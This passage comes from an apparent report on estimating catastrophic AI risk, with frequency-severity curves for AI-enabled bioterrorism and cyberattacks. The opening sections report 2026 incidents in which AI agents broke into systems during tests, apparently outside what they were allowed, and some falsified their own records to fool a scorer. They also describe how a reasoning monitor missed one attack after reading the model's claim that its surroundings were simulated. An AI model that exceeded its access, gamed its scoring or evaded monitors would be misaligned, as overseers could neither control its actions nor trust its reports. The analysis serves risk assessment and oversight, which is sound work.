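| Operators unaware at the time | Yes | Yes, later searches found the incidents |
| Agents working together | Yes, hundreds | No |
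| Hiding their actions | In part: some falsified their own records, mainly to fool the scorer | No |
| Aims beyond the assigned task | Mostly no, though some risked their own score to help the group | No |
| Continuing when people try to stop them | Untested in the period METR studied | Untested |
| Access to a means of killing many people | No | No |

The step that defines loss of control has the least evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, so it could not try to stop it. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs had ended. On concealment, Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the same investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. He also notes that the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the period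 under study, so the table may be incomplete.

The nuclear method needs a count of incidents and a conditional probability. The count depends on the rules discussed in the previous section. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs, and the Hugging Face attack could count as one event or 700. Counting each plan once gives five incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a sixth, from testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.

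The conditional probability is much more uncertain than the number of incidents. Six incidents in a year imply a frequency of 0.000006 catastrophes a year if each had a one-in-a-million chance of growing into one, and 0.006 if the chance was one in a thousand. Finding ten times as many incidents would raise the estimate only tenfold, much less than the thousandfold difference between these two probabilities. The NRC's staff can choose between such values because they know how often pumps and generators fail, but no one has comparable figures for the missing steps in the table.

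Anthropic measured something like a conditional probability for the steps that occurred, by restarting models from points partway through the incidents. One model had stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. It continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its stopping was partly luck. In a simulated copy of the most serious incident, the model involved took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. Even if the figures were accurate, they would cover only the upper rows of the table.

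The incidents also cast doubt on multiplying failure rates. That method works for the depot because a stuck valve has no effect on the alarm. But when Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, it found that the monitor would have missed the most serious incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor made the same error after reading that argument. A single error would therefore have both caused the attack and kept the monitor from flagging it, so multiplying the two failure rates would make the combination look much rarer than it is. Anthropic also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three of the incidents it tested.

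The count is hard to turn into a rate that applies elsewhere, because the rate depends on the denominator. In July, Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, or one in 47,000. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in records that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million records of all kinds and found no others as serious, which lowers the rate to about one in 120 million. A more relevant denominator would be the number of runs in which a model had a difficult task and an unnoticed way out, but no one has published that number. Since even Anthropic's first search was incomplete, counts from companies that have searched less thoroughly are probably too low.

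### Incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database, mostly from news stories. It groups the reports on each incident and lists the developer, the user of the system and the people harmed. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically gathers incidents from news worldwide. The entries range from wrongful arrests and faked videos to fatal crashes of self-driving cars.

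A severity distribution read directly from these entries would be biased, because journalists decide which incidents get in. Suppose that 1,000 incidents kill at least one person for every one that kills at least 100. The tail exponent is then 1.5, because a hundredfold rise in deaths makes events a thousand times rarer. If reporters notice every large incident but only 1% of the small ones, the database shows a ratio of 10 to 1 and an exponent of 0.5. Extending that line to a million deaths would greatly overestimate the frequency. The bias can also run the other way, since a chatbot's bizarre reply makes a good story and a company that suffered an AI-assisted break-in has reasons to keep quiet.

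The number of entries in an incident database may grow because AI is causing more harm, because more people are using it, or because the press is more interested in it. For the deadliest incidents, a single decision about what counts as AI can affect the estimate more than everything else. The AI Incident Database includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after an automated flight-control system pushed the aircraft's nose down. Few people would call that system AI in the sense relevant to frontier models, but excluding the crashes removes one of the largest death tolls in the database.

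Incident records are more useful for learning how attacks unfold. Murray and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Rodriguez and others drew on more than 12,000 AI-related cyber incidents to choose typical attacks, then asked experts which steps took the most effort. Near misses, which the precursor method needs most, rarely reach the news. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. That would give the field something closer to the NRC's compulsory reports.

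### Events that no one has imagined

All of these methods start from past events. *Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, argues that this is the basic mistake. It borrows the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur.

Their model is a compound Poisson process, a standard tool in insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per year, and each causes a loss Z drawn from a severity distribution with mean ξ. The total loss over a period is the sum

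X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_K

where K is the number of catastrophes in that period. The expected loss per year is λξ. (The full version adds slow, continuous changes in risk, which the analysis then sets aside.)

λ is usually estimated as the number of events divided by the number of years, and the variance of that estimate as the same figure divided by the number of years again. With no events, both are zero. An analyst who applied these formulas to the record of AI catastrophes would report with complete certainty that there is no risk, which is worse than reporting the 3/T bound.

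The paper divides catastrophes into three classes: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those that, in its phrase, God alone knows. Unimagined events can become imagined when somebody thinks of them, and either kind becomes observed when it happens. An analyst who looks only at observed events may still pick up a fraction π of the imagined risk, perhaps from the news. Her estimate of the yearly loss is then off by (π − 1)λξ, where λ is the yearly frequency of imagined events and ξ is their average loss. If an imagined epidemic has a yearly frequency of 0.001 and an average toll of 10,000, it adds 10 expected deaths a year. With π = 0.3, she misses seven of them. She also understates the variance of the yearly loss, which depends on the square of each event's size.

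The paper uses the pairing of scenario writers and insurance underwriters described earlier to shrink the unimagined class. After each round, the agency that writes the stories adds the underwriters' figures to those for observed events, publishes the result and starts on another story. Keeping writers and underwriters apart is meant to prevent vivid stories from leading to inflated probability estimates. The paper bases this approach on an American terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to work out their losses from invented attacks, such as a car bomb that scatters radioactive material over Atlanta. That programme deals mainly with losses, so it is a precedent for estimating severity. Estimating frequency this way is harder and largely untried.

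The mathematics supports the proposal less than it appears to. The paper measures the conventional analyst's bias against the underwriters' estimate and assumes that the underwriters' errors in judging losses average out to zero. If the underwriters overestimate the risk by a factor of ten, the formula still counts the analyst's estimate as too low, even when it is closer to the truth. The paper accepts that estimates for an event that has not happened cannot be checked against reality, and it works through a case in which frightened underwriters trigger a needless ban. The case for the proposal therefore depends on whether underwriters can judge such stories well. According to the paper, the best test is to try it.

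A specific scenario, such as a bomb on a named street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, also has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. To place it on the curve, analysts need to estimate the frequency of all attacks that resemble it, without counting any twice. Murray and colleagues do this by first dividing the possible attacks by actor, target and method, and then modelling representative combinations. Scenario writers could use the same categories to find combinations that no scenario covers yet.

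Carpenter and his co-authors list further difficulties. The model assumes that attacks arrive independently, but real attacks may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw. Scenario writers tend to imagine events that resemble what they already know. A misaligned AI system might also prefer harmful actions that people have not yet thought of, so publishing a scenario could change the risk it describes. The paper therefore suggests keeping some scenarios private, but outsiders could not then check the part of the curve that depends on those scenarios.

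## Estimating the biological pathway

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, so assessors cannot extrapolate from past events. They have to estimate the frequency from its components, as the depot's engineers did for the toxic cloud. The best-documented attempt at such an estimate is Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance.

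The scenario covers only individuals and groups of at most five who make and release a contagious virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is defined as an outbreak that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most. The model omits states, larger groups and biological agents that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti regards the result as closer to a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems.

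### Six parameters and where they come from

The model multiplies five parameters to get the yearly chance of an epidemic:

A × L × O × R × E

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also do it in the real world without getting caught. R is the chance that such a person makes a serious attempt in a given year. E is the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

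The evidence for A is good because Righetti started from American degree statistics and scaled them up to the world. L was much harder to estimate because no large laboratory trial had measured it. Righetti combined earlier expert judgements with a new survey and with reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to serve as a guide. To estimate how long an attacker would keep trying, Righetti used terrorist plots, which suggested that about half give up with each doubling of the time required. Righetti then checked this against data on dieters, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

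One source for estimating O is a database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, which lists 48 attempts by individuals who wanted biological agents, 10 of them successful. Righetti used the success rate of plots against American presidents as a lower bound (2 of 32 injured their target) and that of famous heists as an upper bound (18 of 23 succeeded). The right value of O depends on L, because people who have already completed the laboratory work are probably unusually capable and so have a higher chance of completing the remaining steps than an average person.

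R has some of the weakest evidence. Case files of past terrorists suggest about 0.01 attempts per million people per year, and the record of presidential assassination plots suggests 0.1. Some surveyed experts and forecasters gave figures as high as 100. Righetti suspected that they had misread the question and treated their answers as an upper bound. That may be right, but the model therefore sets aside expert opinion on the parameter with the least other evidence.

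E is about 20%. It combines a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Righetti withholds most of the reasoning because it could help an attacker, so outsiders cannot check it.

### The baseline and the AI scenario

The AI scenario assumes that AI systems pass two capability thresholds and that nobody adds safeguards in response. The first is passed when a randomised trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus about as complex as influenza. The second is passed when science graduates using AI produce an attack plan that a panel of national security judges scores at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored about 3.5.

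The table gives Righetti's central values for three groups. Where a cell has two values, the second is for the AI scenario. The rows for capable people and attempts are products of the rows above them.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
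| Operational success (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Capable people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million capable people per year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

The baseline attempts total about 0.0077 a year. Multiplying by 20% gives 0.0015 epidemics a year, or 0.15%, the same as Righetti's central estimate. The AI column comes to 1.1%, close to the 1.05% from Righetti's simulations. The 90% ranges are wide, at 0.02–1.4% for the baseline and 0.15–12.75% with AI.

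O stays the same in the AI scenario because Righetti assumes that the lower ability of the people who can now do the laboratory work roughly offsets AI's help with planning. R doubles for non-experts because more people may try something that is likely to work.

AI multiplies the number of capable people by about 11 but the risk by only seven, because most of the newcomers belong to groups that rarely attempt such attacks. At baseline, PhD biologists are a fifth of the capable people but make three-quarters of the attempts, because they are assumed to be ten times as likely to try as equally capable science graduates. Some reviewers of the report disagreed with this assumption, arguing that people with technical degrees are less prone to extremism. If PhD biologists had the same R as science graduates, the risk would fall to about 0.05% at baseline but only to 0.9% with AI, so AI would multiply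 the risk by about 20 instead of seven.

The report is also inconsistent about O for science graduates, giving 50% in the text but using 26% in the tables. With 50% for both groups of non-experts, the estimates would be 0.19% and 2.0%. Both are well inside the stated ranges, but the second is almost double the headline figure.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and entered their own numbers. Their median was 0.1% a year at baseline [0.01–1%] and 0.6% in the AI scenario [0.1–3.3%]. The median for the experts alone rose only threefold, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before giving their own, which makes their agreement with Righetti weaker evidence. Despite having read the same draft, some pairs of reviewers gave 90% ranges for the same parameter that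 did not overlap. One reviewer complained that the process compounds errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

### From a probability to a curve

Righetti's report contains what is needed for a frequency-severity curve, though Righetti does not draw one. The event rate is 0.0015 a year at baseline and 0.0105 with AI. The severity distribution is that of D, with a mean of about 2.5 million deaths and a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. Righetti based the low end of this range on Ebola and the high end on outbreaks slightly smaller than COVID-19.

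The range could describe variability between epidemics or knowledge uncertainty about the average epidemic. Knowledge uncertainty would belong in the band around the curve. The parameter's name in the report's list of distributions, "average epidemic severity", suggests knowledge uncertainty, but its limits come from real outbreaks, which suggests variability. The curve below uses the variability interpretation.

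In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. If 5% of epidemics kill fewer than 100,000 people and 5% kill more than 10 million, the median is halfway between them on a logarithmic axis, at 1 million. The mean is 2.7 million, close to Righetti's figure. Multiplying the chance of reaching each death toll by the event rate gives the frequency-severity curve.

| Deaths (N) | Chance that an epidemic reaches N | F(N), baseline | F(N), AI scenario | Uplift |
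|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95% | 0.0014 | 0.010 | 0.0086 |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.00075 | 0.0053 | 0.0045 |
| 10 million | 5% | 0.000075 | 0.00053 | 0.00045 |

An epidemic that kills a million people or more therefore happens about once in 1,300 years at baseline and once in 190 years with AI. The AI curve is seven times as high at every severity, because the two thresholds change how often epidemics start but not how severe they get. The AI curve is conditional on the scenario's assumptions.

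Righetti also considers a third threshold, at which AI can design a virus that experts judge comparable to COVID-19. Adding this threshold raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but one epidemic in twenty then kills more than 100 million people. F(100 million) is therefore 0.00065, over a hundred times its value with two thresholds. A capability of this kind raises the curve by a much larger factor at high death tolls than at low ones.

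The area under the baseline curve is 0.0015 × 2.7 million, or about 4,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's headline figure is only 2,000, mainly because it is the median of many simulations, and the median of a right-skewed distribution is lower than its mean. For the AI scenario, the two figures are 28,000 and 14,000.

The left-hand end also needs caution. The curve is almost flat between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths because the lognormal puts hardly any epidemics there, although an outbreak that health authorities stop at 20,000 deaths seems quite plausible. The model has no severity distribution below 10,000 deaths. At a floor of 50 deaths, F must lie between 0.0015, the frequency of epidemics, and 0.0077, the frequency of attempts. That range excludes attacks with agents that do not spread, which would add to F. Such attacks have killed few people so far. Righetti cites a review that counted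 nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019.

### The tail above 10 million deaths

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a worldwide record of large epidemics over four centuries. They found that the rate of epidemics has varied widely over time and that the probability of an epidemic falls only slowly as its intensity rises. Righetti describes their distribution as a Pareto, another name for the power law of the previous section. Under a lognormal, the probability would fall increasingly steeply as intensity rises.

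A Pareto tail and the lognormal can agree across the range people usually discuss. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 1, starting at 1 million deaths, matches the lognormal at 1 million and 10 million. The next table compares them at baseline, assuming no epidemic can kill more than eight billion people.

| Deaths (N) | F(N), lognormal | F(N), Pareto tail | Expected deaths per year from epidemics of N or more, lognormal | The same, Pareto tail |
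|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 3,700 | 7,500 |
| 10 million | 0.000075 | 0.000075 | 1,600 | 5,800 |
| 100 million | 0.00000075 | 0.0000075 | 120 | 4,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.0000000006 | 0.00000075 | 1 | 2,300 |

At 100 million deaths the Pareto tail is ten times as high as the lognormal, and at a billion it is more than a thousand times as high. With the Pareto tail, expected deaths roughly double, and all of the increase comes from epidemics that kill more than 10 million people. The results are also sensitive to the tail in Righetti's own calculations, where cutting the lognormal off at 10 million lowers the mean from 2.7 to 1.7 million. Most of the sources the report compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the averages drop to between 0.4 and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million.

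Marani's data favour the slower decline, but they describe natural epidemics. An attacker trying to kill people will probably avoid the mildest viruses, and may have to settle for one that is easy to make. The experts in Righetti's survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical record implies. One reviewer pointed out that scientists could develop a vaccine sooner if they knew the virus's genetic sequence from the start. This evidence is too weak to show which tail is right, so an assessment should publish the curve with both. Neither tail includes a separate probability that an engineered pathogen kills everyone, which needs its own analysis.

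The historical data also need converting before they fit on the graph. Marani and colleagues define intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration, which gives the share of humanity killed per year. Righetti converts this to deaths per event by assuming that an epidemic lasts two years. COVID-19 shows how much duration matters. By Righetti's count, it caused about 20 million excess deaths over three years, far more than the early recorded tolls.

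Marani and colleagues estimate that a natural epidemic as intense as the 1918–20 influenza now recurs about every 400 years on average (95% interval 332 to 489). In the AI scenario, lone attackers cause an epidemic with 10 million or more deaths about once in 1,900 years. Even if AI passed both thresholds, such disasters would still occur naturally more often.

### A survey with a wider scope

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems.

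Only the values at 100,000 deaths are comparable. Righetti's baseline curve is at 0.14% there, about half the survey's figure. The survey's figure should be higher because it covers laboratory accidents and attacks by anyone, but the gap seems surprisingly small. If both figures are right, accidents, states and organised groups together cause only slightly more large epidemics than lone attackers do, although lone attackers are supposed to be among the least capable. Either Righetti's estimate is too high, the survey's is too low, or the medians of two different panels cannot be subtracted in this way.

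The studies are not independent either. Righetti helped write the survey paper and used the survey's answers for several parameters in the model. The five superforecasters who reviewed the model had also taken part in the survey. But Righetti arrived at 0.15% without knowing that the survey's median was 0.3%.

The survey is more informative about safeguards, which Righetti's AI scenario leaves out. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if, in addition, AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These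 measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. If they worked equally well against lone attackers, Righetti's 1.05% would fall to about 0.25%, lowering the whole AI curve to about a quarter of its height. In the model, the AI safeguards keep L from rising, while screening lowers O.

Conditional forecasts can be unreliable, however. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. A later panel, whose members had seen AI systems pass that test, still put the risk at 0.3% rather than 1.5%. The panel had different members, but so large a gap suggests that forecasters react more strongly to a hypothetical capability than to a real one.

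### Laboratory trials with novices

That later panel was forecasting the results of a trial that measures something close to L, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group, which is not a significant difference.

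The trial does not rule out a moderate effect. The AI group got further in almost every part of the work, and a statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

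The pooled estimate for the core tasks together was a factor of 1.3, with an upper limit of 2.35. Multiplying L by 1.3 for both groups of non-experts raises Righetti's baseline from 0.15% to about 0.17%, and using the upper limit raises it to 0.20%. Both increases are far below the first threshold of an extra 10 percentage points. The models were from mid-2025, so these results don't show how soon newer ones might reach the threshold.

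The trial provides little evidence about the other parameters. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed most of the obstacles that O represents. Participants also worked on separate tasks and did not have to combine them into a complete project, so the 5–7% success rates are not direct estimates of L. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial, which is another reason not to count the model, the survey and the trial as three separate lines of evidence.

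Before seeing the results, the panel's 77 members gave a median forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The virologists were the furthest off, with 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the panel lowered its median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Righetti's L relies partly on expert judgement of how well novices would do, so these forecasting errors are a reason to treat it with suspicion.

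The panel also considered a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it succeed. Given that result, its median estimate of the outbreak risk roughly doubled. In Righetti's model, the baseline risk also doubles, from 0.15% to 0.30%, when both groups of non-experts become five times as likely to succeed and everything else stays the same. The increase is much less than fivefold because PhD biologists account for most of the baseline risk.

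No comparable trial with trained biologists appears to have been published. In the AI scenario, Righetti assumes, based on judgement alone, that AI doubles their L from 20% to 40%. This change by itself would raise the baseline to 0.27%, a larger increase than the upper limit for novices in the trial would produce.

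## Estimating the cyber pathway

Computer worms have already caused billions of dollars in losses, so assessors of the cyber pathway have a record of large events, which the biological pathway lacks. But that record measures harm in money. Two of the most detailed attempts to estimate how much AI adds to the risk, by SaferAI (an AI risk management organisation) and GovAI, also measure harm in money and give no death toll.

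### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI published its method in December 2025. Murray and colleagues describe it in general terms, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is a ransomware attack, in which an experienced criminal group locks a small company's files and demands payment to unlock them.

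The first step is to choose scenarios from the possible combinations of attacker, target and method. The team favoured those common in the past and dropped unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

The second step splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the model, an attack has several stages and succeeds only if the attacker gets through all of them. If each of four stages succeeds 56% of the time, the attack succeeds 10% of the time. Raising the success rate of each stage to 62% raises that of the attack to 15%.

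In the third step, the team set a baseline without AI. They used reports from security companies, the police and government agencies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A cybersecurity expert checked each model. Even the baseline is partly guesswork, because victims often keep attacks quiet and attackers rarely publicise their failures.

The fourth step is to pick indicators of what an AI system can do. The team chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

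In the fifth step, experts estimate the factors again, this time assuming that attackers have an AI system that can solve every task up to a given difficulty. This links benchmark scores to risk. Murray and others had tried the idea earlier with one benchmark and one factor. The ransomware model has ten factors, counting each stage of the attack separately, and five difficulty levels, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range for each. The team approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them.

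The sixth step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range for the expected damage per year.

With invented values, the ransomware calculation looks like this:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
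| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 | 22% |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 41% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $270 million | 2.7 | |

The last column gives each factor's share of the total multiplier, 2.7, using the team's own method. Because the factors multiply, each share is the logarithm of that factor's multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total.

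### Where the models found uplift

In seven of the nine models, attackers using the best AI available in October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, where AI helps write convincing personal emails. An AI system that could solve all the chosen tasks raised the risk further. No single factor explained most of the uplift across the models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The nine models are not a representative sample of cyberattacks, because the team left out scenarios in which they expected little uplift.

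The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where AI appeared to lower the risk. Part of the explanation is a belief that current AI tools would get in the way of such skilled attackers. The rest is probably an artefact. For quantities such as damage, the method calculates the mean as

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is then $4.8 million. If the estimate with AI is most likely $2.5 million, with a range of $1 million to $4 million, the mean is only $2.5 million. The most likely damage has gone up by a quarter, but the mean has fallen by almost half because the second range is narrower. Murray and colleagues found that narrow ranges of this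 kind had contributed to the apparent reductions.

The narrow ranges came from simulated experts. Human experts estimated the uplift only for the ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight risk models, the team told Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. Where both groups gave estimates, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and always within 15%. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

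Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Some human answers were questionable, since one expert put a factor that AI should have raised at a third of its baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty. But if the gap is similar in the other eight models, they understate the uplift that human experts would estimate. The human experts also became much less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while the simulated experts did not. An uncertainty band based on the simulated experts would therefore be too narrow for the most capable AI, where it matters most.

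### Independent factors and missing tails

SaferAI's team acknowledges that its models treat the factors as independent. The stages of an attack are a partial exception, because experts estimate each stage assuming the attacker has completed the previous one. Suppose the number of attacks and the damage per attack each have an even chance of being normal or three times as high. If the two are independent, total damage is nine times the normal level a quarter of the time and four times normal on average. If profitable attacks attract more criminals, so that both factors are always high together, total damage is nine times normal half the time and five times normal on average. If big losses make companies improve their defences, so that one factor is high only when the other is normal, total damage is always three times normal. Across these cases, the average varies moderately, from three to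 five times normal, but the chance of the worst outcome varies from zero to one half.

The models also omit defenders' use of AI and assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system. Both choices raise the estimates.

The bigger obstacle to drawing a frequency-severity curve is that the simulation estimates expected damage per year. The spread in its results reflects knowledge uncertainty about that average, not the severity distribution of single events. In the table above, the AI scenario has 450 successful attacks a year at $600,000 each, so F($600,000) is 450 and F($1 billion) is zero. A single $10 billion attack every 37 years would have the same expected damage of $270 million a year but a completely different curve. Murray and colleagues recognise that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount, and recommend modelling the tail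 of the damage separately. They also advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### GovAI's study of computer worms

A worm is malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, so a single release can cause damage worldwide. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. Halstead and Righetti argue that the main obstacle for an attacker is developing an "elite exploit", which can take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything.

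Their model divides potential attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, it multiplies the chance that its members could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. If the result for class i is pᵢ, the yearly chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected yearly damage from the first major worm. The model covers only the first worm because that attack might prompt either better security or copycat attacks.

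Halstead and Righetti put the chance of being able to develop an elite exploit within a year at 95% for the most capable states, 33% for the next tier, 6% for a team of ten experienced hackers, and 0.1% for an individual professional. The last figure relies on the simplifying assumption that everyone in a class is equally capable. There may be 10,000 or more individual professionals, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Halstead and Righetti found no elite exploits used in attacks since 2020 that came from such hackers, so the true chance per person is probably far below 0.1%. Even so, the chance that at least one person in a class succeeds depends heavily on whether its members succeed or fail together.

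To check the model, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed people directly. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts, two of whom took a shorter version of the survey, answered the main questions on total risk. They estimated the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, first assuming no further progress in AI, and then in a scenario where a study at the end of 2025 finds that a freely downloadable AI model without safeguards enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months.

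The median expert's answer rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled to 15%, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%. The experts' estimate of expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the superforecasters' rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

There were so few experts that replacing one or two could have changed the median considerably. GovAI chose them partly because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. But the experts did not see the researchers' own estimates, so their answers are more independent than those of the reviewers of Righetti's biological model.

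The scenario has also become less hypothetical. The median forecast for when AI would reach this capability was 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, but both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking skills. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative. They did not think AI had met the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they could not rule out that a version without those safeguards would meet it.

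The study covers only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release. Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) describes a worm directed by an AI model that looks for weaknesses in each target. According to the article, even small models that anyone can download are now good enough for this. The study also doesn't cover attacks that an AI system starts by itself, as in the break-ins during tests in 2026. A full cyber curve would need to include both kinds of attack.

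### Points on a dollar curve

The survey's $10 billion question gives a point on a curve with dollars on the horizontal axis. The answers are probabilities of at least one event in a year, so they must first be converted to frequencies. If worms arrive independently at a steady rate, a probability p corresponds to a frequency of −ln(1 − p) per year. For the experts, 12% becomes 0.12 a year and 41% becomes 0.53, so the frequency rises more than fourfold while the probability rises 3.5-fold.

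Past losses give two more points on the curve. Since 2009, two data-damaging worms have each caused at least $1 billion in damage, both in 2017. WannaCry, apparently a North Korean attempt to raise money, cost about $1–4 billion. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide, cost roughly $10 billion. That is two events of at least $1 billion, and one of at least $10 billion, in about 16 years.

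| Loss of at least | Basis | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Record since 2009 | 0.13 |
| $10 billion | Record since 2009 | 0.06 |
| $10 billion | Superforecasters, baseline | 0.05 |
| $10 billion | Experts, baseline | 0.12 |
| $10 billion | Superforecasters, with AI capability | 0.16 |
| $10 billion | Experts, with AI capability | 0.53 |

One event in 16 years is too little data to show which group has the better baseline, since it is consistent with any rate from about 0.002 to 0.35 a year at 95% confidence. That event, NotPetya, may not have caused $10 billion in losses. The most careful estimate Halstead and Righetti found adds $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue at firms further down their supply chains, for a total of about $12 billion at 2026 prices. It leaves out Ukrainian companies, which had most of the infections, but it also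 counts sales that may have gone to competitors. A rougher estimate, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives $2.6 billion, which would leave no $10 billion worm in the record.

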